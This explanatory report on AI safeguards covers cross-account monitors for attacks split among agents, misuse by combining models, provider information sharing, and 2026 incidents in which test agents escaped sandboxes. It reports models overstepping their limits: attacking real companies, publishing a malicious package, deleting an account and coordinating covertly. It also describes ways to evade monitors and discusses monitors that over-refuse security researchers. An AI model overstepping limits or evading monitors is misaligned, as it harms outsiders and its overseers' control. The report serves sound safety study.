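Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. To test it, they built an attack in which an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, had the overall goal and gave GPT-5.2 agents narrow jobs, described as ordinary engineering, in separate conversations. Each goal was to find a hidden piece of text in a security exercise. GPT-OSS-120B solved none of ten hard exercises alone but 37% to 40% with the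 agents' help. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack divided within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among accounts.

The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the text into a list of numbers, *e*, so that similar texts get similar lists. The monitor compares *e* with the centre *c*<sub>j</sub> of each existing group of requests and finds the closest group, j\* = argmax<sub>j</sub> ⟨e, c<sub>j</sub>⟩. The request joins that group if the match is close enough, whoever sent it, and otherwise starts a new group.
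3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The monitor sends a request for review if its own score is high but not high enough for an immediate refusal. It also does so if the highest scores in the group add up to more than a set threshold.
4. A judge reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious entries and allows or refuses it. Its instructions tell it to take evidence from several sessions more seriously than repetition within one.

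Comparing a request with group centres takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Since few requests reach the judge, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

A simple calculation shows why grouping can help. Suppose that 20% of an attack's requests look mildly suspicious, compared with 5% of harmless requests. Flagging every such request would give a recall of 20% per request and a false-positive rate of 5%. Now suppose that the monitor has groups of 20 related requests and flags any group with at least four suspicious ones. If the requests are independent, the chance of a flag is:

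Harmful group: P(X ≥ 4) = 59%, where X ~ Binomial(20, 0.20)

Harmless group: P(X ≥ 4) = 1.6%, where X ~ Binomial(20, 0.05)

Combining weak signals has produced a fairly strong one. If the fragments looked exactly like ordinary requests, as in Hu and Wang's bound, the scores would contain no signal to combine.

The monitor also has to group the requests correctly. If it splits the 20 harmful requests into two groups of ten, the chance that it flags at least one group falls from 59% to 23%. Harmless requests are also not really independent, since requests from twenty students taking the same security course may all look mildly suspicious for the same innocent reason.

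### How much the shared memory helped

The researchers hid 50 divided attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
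| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, more lenient about false alarms | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more lenient about false alarms | 85.0% | 4.30% |

This comparison is cleaner than Anthropic's tests of its exchange classifier because both monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger judge can't explain the gain. However, the new monitor checked doubtful requests a second time, which might have helped somewhat even without evidence from other accounts.

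At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the difference is about five more attacks caught out of 50. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless conversations, but this gives little evidence of how the monitor would do against other attacks. The larger background also hurt detection less than the fall from over 81% to 65.8% suggests, because the 65.8% comes from a stricter setting. At a false-positive rate of 4.30%, the monitor caught nearly as many attacks as it had with the smaller background.

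The new monitor also limited how far attacks got. By the researchers' measure of the slowest detections, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before detection, about 30% fewer than the 37.2 they took under the standard monitor. The measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so some of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, and could see all its scores and groups. They found two main weaknesses, both consistent with the calculation above. Superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack over neighbouring groups, which delayed review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to consider several related groups at once, remove duplicates and show the judge only the most suspicious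 entries.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because testers who were refused tried variants of the same prompt from other accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, text beyond the first few thousand tokens didn't help further. The testers also tried to mislead the judge by planting fake approvals in its evidence, and the monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which they did so.

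### Four hundred wrongful refusals

A false-positive rate of 1.47% sounds low, but the larger test had 27,200 harmless conversations for 272 harmful ones:

0.0147 × 27,200 ≈ 400

The monitor would therefore wrongly refuse something in about 400 conversations. Even if it also refused something in all 272 harmful ones, only 40% of the affected conversations would be harmful. The true share is probably lower, because recall here is the share of whole attacks caught, and the monitor can catch an attack by refusing a single request in one of the attack's conversations. At the more lenient setting, wrongful refusals rise to about 1,170.

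Far fewer than one in a hundred real conversations involve misuse, so an even smaller share of the refusals would be correct. For comparison, Anthropic's final exchange classifier, which targets different content, refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, it would refuse about 14 of the 27,200.

The mistakes would also fall mainly on security teams and their students. They make many of the same requests as attackers, often from several accounts at one organisation, which is the pattern the judge looks for. According to the judge's instructions, the policy may block legitimate defensive work. A company could reduce the damage by sending some flags to investigators instead of refusing the requests, but an attack might then finish before anyone read the flag.

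### Work that one company never sees

Even a monitor that covers all of a company's accounts can miss an attack, because attackers can do part of the work elsewhere. In the 2025 benchmark, OpenAI would have seen only the harmless-looking parts of each question. The small model that split the questions and combined the answers could have run on the attacker's own computer.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured what an attacker gains from using two models. The task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, for 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Weaker open models usually agreed but often weren't capable enough. So the researchers asked Claude for a sound program, without mentioning the flaw, and then had the weaker model add the flaw.

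| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The first column gives each model's better result from doing the task in one go or in two steps. Llama 2 70B gained almost nothing from splitting the task when it worked alone, so the improvement came from adding the second model. However, the gains varied widely, and another language model, GPT-4, graded the programs.

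Claude only wrote secure code, as it does for many programmers. No monitor at Anthropic, however good, could have distinguished this request from theirs, so none could have fixed the mismatch. Jones and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm in this way.

These models are old, and the gain depends on the gap in capability between the two models. In the 2025 benchmark, the open model Qwen3-235B scored 73% on the biology questions both alone and with help from GPT-5. In the 2026 experiments, GLM-5 solved 90% of the security exercises alone and did no better when it gave disguised jobs to GPT-5.2. An attacker whose own model can do the whole job doesn't need a guarded one, so the company that runs the guarded model has no record of the misuse.

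### What companies can share

Sharing information between companies helps when the rest of an operation runs through another company's service. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to an account that was writing batches of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 people across more than 20 dating apps. A second company's model suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and a third model made pictures. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found.

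If developers don't share information, a refusal may only send the user elsewhere. The operator of the biology platform programmed it to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see from its own records that Claude had refused, but the answer was in the competitor's records.

Anthropic often shares indicators, such as web domains, network addresses and patterns of behaviour, which reveal much less about users than transcripts do. But an indicator can point to the wrong person. The hacker who used stolen keys hid among the rightful owners' requests, so a warning about those accounts could have got the victims banned elsewhere. Network addresses are also ambiguous. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from two of its competitors, because resellers often serve several companies.

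### Privacy

A monitor that works across accounts stores what each person writes and compares it with what strangers write. Someone may therefore be refused because of other people's requests, and the company can't fully explain the refusal without revealing those requests.

Some services promise not to keep any customer data. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but the biology platform used such a service to hide its researchers' requests. Anthropic now argues that offering advanced help with biology safely will require retaining some data and checking who users are and where they work.

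Investigations can also expose the data of people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a different model, but Anthropic's investigators could see these requests, which included internal company documents and working passwords.

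A wide search mostly finds innocent people. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In its biology cases, it withheld the scientists' institutions and countries because it did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and identifying them could have put them at risk.

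## Test agents that reached real computer systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. In a common test, a *capture-the-flag exercise*, the model attacks a made-up company's machines to find a hidden piece of text. It works in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate it by limiting which files, tools and networks it can reach. Developers switch off the usual safeguards against hacking for these tests to see everything the model can do. This is safe only if the sandbox isolates the model, and in 2026 several sandboxes did not.

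### The incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review that followed. Anthropic checked 141,006 of its test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

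All four happened in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

| Model | Why it went beyond the exercise | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Copied user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
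| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | The run timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down partway through | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Entered an outsider's machine and read personal information | It used up its token budget |

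Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error. In a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said that Irregular had made the error. According to Willison, Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Because the same supplier was involved each time, these incidents are weak evidence of how often sandboxes fail in general, but they do show that models from three developers attacked real companies when a connection was open.

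Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic didn't say how many of the 141,006 had an open connection, so the rate among those that did could be much higher.

### One assumption under several safeguards

The tests relied on assumptions at several levels:

| Level | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The test machines can't reach the internet | They could, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew |
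| Test software | The target stays available, and the model can give up if the task becomes impossible | Two targets became unreachable, and in one of those runs the command for giving up failed |
| Instructions | The model has a true description of its surroundings | The description was false, and the prompt set no limits on where to look |
| Model judgement | A model that reaches a real system will notice and stop | Only one of the seven runs stopped for this reason |

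The assumption that the network connection was closed failed first, and other assumptions failed with it. The instructions were false only because the connection was open, which also made it dangerous to switch off the hacking safeguards. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

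This was partly a level mismatch. An attack on a simulated company can use the same command as an attack on a real one, so a check that reads only the command can't tell them apart. A network check could have distinguished them, because any connection to an outside address meant something was wrong.

### Whether the models could have known

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had received false information. It revised this view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

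When shown the results of the model's actions one at a time, other copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described its surroundings as real after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies did not see the context in which Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation.

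In a second experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the live internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of continuations.

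Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. In restarted runs, it continued to interact with the company's site 69% of the time, and 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was harmless reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Clear limits on the exercise would probably have prevented this behaviour, but more evidence that the site was real would not have.

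Reminders of those limits also worked on Mythos 5, though not for long. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic inserted these reminders when the model was already well into an attack, so a rule stated at the start might stay effective for longer.

Letting the model give up also helped. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its target.

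The models therefore had enough information to do better. Their judgement operated at the same level as the failure, but it was a weak safeguard, and the false instructions weakened it further.

### Monitors that read the model's excuses

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the figure rose to about 50%. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to make the same mistake. Giving a monitor more text can therefore make it less effective if that text is the agent's own justification.

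Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions in Claude Code before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The internal model's attack looked much like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions allowed.

The classifiers that protect Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, because the assignment itself was to attack a computer, so the test would be impossible to run with them on.

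Anthropic has since built a monitor for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built it in response to them, so that result doesn't show how well it would catch a different kind of escape.

### Cutting the connection

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in network filtering, and OpenAI's main remedy acts on the network. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

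OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training has no access to the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Isolation protects outsiders whatever the model concludes about its surroundings. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the network had been closed as intended. But a network meant to be closed can have openings that nobody knows about. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the company's strongest models found when they attacked its defences, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI is much better off finding these itself, but it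 has to keep searching as models improve.

Isolating test agents from the internet also does little to protect the developer's internal systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

A fast stop helps only once a person or system has ordered it. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At that length, it would have acted once every 19 to 65 seconds, or at most about twice in 35 seconds. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an earlier OpenAI rule that gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false before the process had to stop. At the same pace, Mythos 5 would take roughly 28 to 94 actions in that time.

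Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has done. Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour, and in that time 15 machines installed it.

### Training the model to stay inside

The other remedy is to make models less willing to leave. Anthropic trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version of the model trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Like the agents that chat training had failed to prepare, the model needed training that covered the situation in which it would go wrong.

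Later models do much better in tests. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful, such as a file or a password, placed outside. A stronger sandbox surrounds each weakened one. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used something from outside without a reasonable justification in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For the newest models, including Mythos 5.2, the figure was 0.6% to 1.6%.

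O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that the newest models still reached past the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. These models usually did not misuse what they found there. The scenarios are meant to be tempting, so none of these rates predicts how often this happens in ordinary work.

Comparisons with Mythos 5 also make other models look safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were only 21% and 22%, so much of the improvement on that test reflects how unusually badly Mythos 5 did. The evidence of improvement is stronger in a separate set of simulated tasks that no model could finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. There, attempts to get out fell from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for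 Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which makes all these results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. The 0.6% to 1.6% could be too low as a guide to what the newest models would do on a real network, because models may behave better when they think they are being tested. It could also be too high, because in the capture-the-flag simulations Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake.

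### Agents that need the internet

Network isolation can't protect outside systems when an agent needs internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 that access in a capture-the-flag exercise, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. No sandbox had failed in these runs, because the internet access was intended.

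The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. But an agent that books travel or answers email needs that access to do its job. Its operator can limit it to certain sites, or let it download software but not publish any. However, a rule that only restricts destinations allows an email to a permitted address whether it contains a harmless reply or a stolen file.

Harm can also spread between agents through permitted connections. According to Fortune (2026), before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, warns that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents would have what a computer worm needs to spread. Each agent could be in its own sandbox, but its owner couldn't close those channels without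 making it much less useful.

For these agents, the model's judgement and the monitoring of its actions matter more, and both depend on knowing what the task permits. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to give the same list to a live monitor. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake and the model does have access.

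Clear instructions had a large effect in the Siren tests too. When O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox and its limits in the prompt and told models to stop and report if they lacked access, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. When the researchers also added auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. The researchers could describe the boundary in those tests in advance. For an agent that works across the open internet, somebody has to decide where the boundary is, and the agent will meet sites and requests that nobody anticipated.

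## How to find out which level a failure belongs to

In all eight cases, a safeguard worked on one unit while the harm was in another. Knowing this isn't enough to fix the safeguards, because they lacked different things.

| Case | The safeguard works on | The harm is in | What was missing | Did a wider view help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings of answers | The first few tokens | The whole answer | Training coverage | Not needed, since the model already read every earlier token |
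| Questions and answers | Each one separately | The exchange | Information | Yes for code words, by logic more than by measurement |
| Long conversations | One message or reply | Weeks of conversation | Information, training coverage, and someone to act on flags | Partly, but some chatbots got worse with more history |
| Chat training for agents | Refusals in chat | Actions over a run | Training coverage | Not needed, since the agent could see its own run |
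| Steps of a longer task | One action | The run | Information, and for injections the right question | Yes, if the monitor rated the agent's action |
| Groups of agents | One message | The combined result | Information, and a way to fit the pieces together | Not by itself |
| Many accounts | One conversation | A campaign | Information, some of it at other companies | Yes, moderately |
| Test agents | A run that everyone thought was sealed off | Real computer systems | Power to act in time, and true instructions | Little, and one monitor did better with less to read |

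The safeguard lacked information in five of the cases, so more context is an obvious remedy for those. In the two cases caused by training alone, the model already had all the information it needed. But these entries are judgements about past failures, and an engineer needs an experiment to find out whether a new failure is a level mismatch.

### Changing the view and the detector separately

The limit that Hu and Wang proved suggests one. For a monitor with a given view, recall minus false-positive rate can't exceed *D*, the total variation distance between what the monitor sees in harmful cases and what it sees in harmless ones. Let *A* be the difference the monitor actually achieves. A perfect monitor would have an *A* of 1, so the shortfall splits into two parts:

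1 − A = (1 − D) + (D − A)

No monitor with that view can remove the first part, 1 − D. A better monitor could remove the rest.

Suppose 40% of leaking emails contain wording that harmless emails never have, and the other 60% read exactly like harmless ones. Then *D* is 0.4. If a company's message check catches 25% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails, *A* is 0.2 and the shortfall is 0.8. A better message check could recover at most 0.2 of that. Recovering the other 0.6 would require information beyond the email itself.

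Nobody knows *D* in practice, but two experiments give an idea of it. In the first, the engineer strengthens the detector without changing the view, for example by using a larger model, better training or a better question. In the second, the engineer widens the view without changing the detector.

| Stronger detector, same view | Same detector, wider view | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall | Errors stay | A weak safeguard at the right level |
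| Errors stay | Errors fall | A level mismatch |
| Errors fall | Errors fall | Some evidence was in the narrow view, and the wider one adds to it or makes it easier to use |
| Errors stay | Errors stay | The monitor needs both changes at once, or evidence that neither view contains |

Trying a stronger detector on the same view is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If it succeeds, the view must have contained the evidence, but if it fails, an even stronger detector might still succeed. Widening the view can't reduce *D*, because an ideal monitor could ignore the extra text, but it can reduce *A*, because real monitors don't ignore it. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and others in which monitors often did better with less to read.

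The experiment should count a flag as a success only if it comes in time to prevent the harm. Otherwise, a monitor that reads the complete run after the email has been sent will appear to solve the problem.

Even a clear result doesn't show which evidence is missing. According to *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), the limit applies to everything a monitor receives, including any reference records, but it doesn't show which relations an agent's checks leave out. The paper uses a separate experiment, called a "coverage intervention", to find them. For the email agent, an engineer could give the checker the names of the files the agent has read, then their confidentiality labels, then their contents, and see which addition reduces errors.

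When a detector fails, an engineer should vary its training examples before concluding that its inputs lack the needed information. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested monitors that used a model's hidden states, among other inputs, to predict whether an agent would obey an instruction planted by an attacker. A probe raised early alarms in all 99 runs where the agent met the attack but stayed safe, so it had learned to detect the attack rather than the decision to obey. The researchers then retrained the probe using only runs that contained an attack, 141 in which the agent went on to act unsafely and the 99 safe ones. The same hidden states now gave some warning before the unsafe action.

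### Which cases pass the test

Pramod and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of how much a monitor sees, because two of their monitors differed only in whether they saw the current message or the whole run so far. Seeing the whole run closed about half of the gap to a perfect AUC on decomposed tasks and about four fifths on injections. The monitor that saw only the current message already had an AUC above 0.9 on both, so the level accounted for only a small part of a monitor's performance.

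The comparison of questions is slightly less controlled, because the monitor that rated intent also judged more messages, so it had more chances to raise a false alarm.

The monitor that compared requests across accounts also nearly passes, except for its second check of doubtful requests. Mishra and colleagues' test of classifiers with and without the answer nearly passes too, except for how they trained the classifiers.

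In two cases, researchers used training to remove most of the errors without changing what the safeguard could see. Qi and colleagues did this for answers that begin badly, and Anthropic for agents that had learned safety mainly in chat. By this test, both safeguards were weak, even though the developers had trained them on one unit and relied on them in another.

Several results that look like evidence for a wider view come from comparisons where something else changed too. Anthropic's exchange classifier was also a larger model, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor also had information about the type of task, and OpenAI retrained ChatGPT as well as giving it summaries of past conversations.

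Hu and Wang conclude that detection recovered only when the monitor's view changed, not when the local classifier was stronger. But the monitor that succeeded also scored the pieces in a new way, which fits the last row of the table of diagnoses. In another of their experiments, a simple probe of single messages was enough for detection.

Anthropic ran a test that changed only what a monitor could see. When it hid a test agent's written reasoning, the monitor flagged far more of the agent's actions.

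### Looking for the failure before it happens

These experiments need recorded failures, but engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries also search for failures in advance, using methods that treat safety as a property of a whole system. One of these methods is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for people who want to use it on real projects.

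The method assumes that an accident can happen even when no part has failed. For example, rental cars on Washington State's car ferries once would not start after the crossing, although the ferry and the cars' anti-theft devices had worked as intended. The rental company had installed the devices to disable any car that moved with its engine off, and the ferry had moved the cars.

STPA has four steps:

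1. The analysts list the losses that somebody would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions.
2. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets.
3. They go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe.
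4. They work out why a controller might act unsafely, and why a safe command might have no effect.

For the agent that reads files and sends email, one loss is the exposure of confidential information, and another is work that never reaches the people who need it. One hazard for the first loss is that a message containing confidential information is on its way to an outsider. "The agent has read a confidential file" is not a hazard, because the agent has to read such files to prepare its reports. Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight" for the same reason.

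In the control structure, the security team writes rules for a checker. The checker can place a hold on outgoing email, and the agent operates the file reader and the email program. As feedback, the checker receives only the action that the agent proposes next. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the hold:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide it | The checker places no hold when the agent has copied confidential figures into an email | Exposure |
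| The controller provides it when it does harm | The checker holds an urgent warning to a customer that contains nothing confidential | Lost work |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The checker places the hold after the email has gone | Exposure |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The checker lifts the hold when the session ends, but the file's contents are still in the agent's memory | Exposure |

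Leveson and Thomas write that these four kinds are provably complete, although each has subtypes. The last kind applies only to actions with a duration, such as a hold. Tests of monitors usually measure the first two kinds, as missed cases and false alarms, and often neglect the other two.

The fourth step is to determine whether the failure comes from a level mismatch. It would if the checker placed no hold because it couldn't see which files the agent had read. But the checker might also see the file and not know that it is confidential, or follow a rule that exempts the recipient. Or it might hold the email while the agent puts the same figures in a shared calendar. These causes can be sorted using the four things any controller needs, as listed in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022): a goal, the ability to affect the system, the ability to observe it, and a correct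 model of how it works. Letting the checker see more would improve only its ability to observe.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent very like this one. In its example, a user adds a calendar appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. No attacker is involved, and updating the calendar and sending the email are both part of the agent's job.

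They started from what each person values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the colleagues, and turned each value into a loss and then a requirement. From these they derived two exact rules. The first is that an email must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, and information that the agent derives from private information stays at least as private. The second is that every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each participant. Without the second rule, a system could comply by blocking all email.

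Doshi and colleagues then wrote a formal model of such a system and had a program search every possible run up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent and none when they were applied, and the rules still allowed harmless runs. This result is about the model. A real system would also need correct privacy labels on all its data, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules.

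*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. The company is based on public documents from real developers. The analysis found a level mismatch without needing an accident to reveal it. The rules for what agents may do can loosen gradually, but code review, the only later check, assesses each change separately rather than their combined effect. The analysis also found that slow monitoring can make a correct order to stop useless.

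Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found everything that older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but they teach the method and so are not neutral judges of it. STPA is also a worst-case method by design, so it can't show how often a failure happens or whether a repair works. It is good for finding a possible mismatch, which the two experiments can then test.

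### Whether safety is a property of the model

If accidents come from the way parts interact, testing one part cannot show that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue much the same about the misuse of language models. A phishing email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The text is ordinary; only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any email like this.

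The test's *D* is close to zero for a model that sees only the request. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong where attackers use what the model has written. They also expect accounts to be easier to judge than single queries, because an account may have made hundreds of queries. The monitors with a memory support this, as long as the attacker doesn't open a new account.

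Their claim is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents or prompt injection, and they don't call safety training useless. They also grant that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They first counted intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the image has agreed.

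Their biology example has held up less well. They argued in early 2024 that dangerous information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard steps were in the laboratory, where most questions are about biology in general. Much more capable models can now help with more than finding published facts.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the first International AI Safety Report for defining safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability. A reliable face-recognition system can help a government persecute a minority, while a weather model can be wrong without causing harm because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Developers should therefore decide what would be unsafe in a particular use and derive the model's requirements from that. Kroll, Smart and colleagues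 (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly argue that benchmark scores are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

Dobbe acknowledges that the report's definition also mentions malicious use and costly malfunctions, so it covers more than outputs. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms seems too strong. An agent that blackmails people less often is safer in nearly every setting, even if no setting makes it completely safe.

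Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either don't help. One danger that supports this arises when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Users can then run the model on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers, account bans or network limits. The only safeguards left are those inside the model. These are weak because a little further training on harmful examples can remove them, but the developer can't add others after the release.

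The other danger is knowledge that is harmful in almost anyone's hands, such as complete instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. The harm is recognisable in the answer itself, so training a model to refuse, or never teaching it the information, is a safeguard at the right level. A few researchers with a good reason to ask will be denied an answer, but far fewer people will be affected than if models stopped writing emails.

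Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where people can recognise misuse, which for phishing is outside the model. Cullen asks where it makes sense to intervene. A developer that has published its weights may be able to work only on the model, even if it knows that misuse can be recognised only elsewhere.

### Whether a good score carries over to another level

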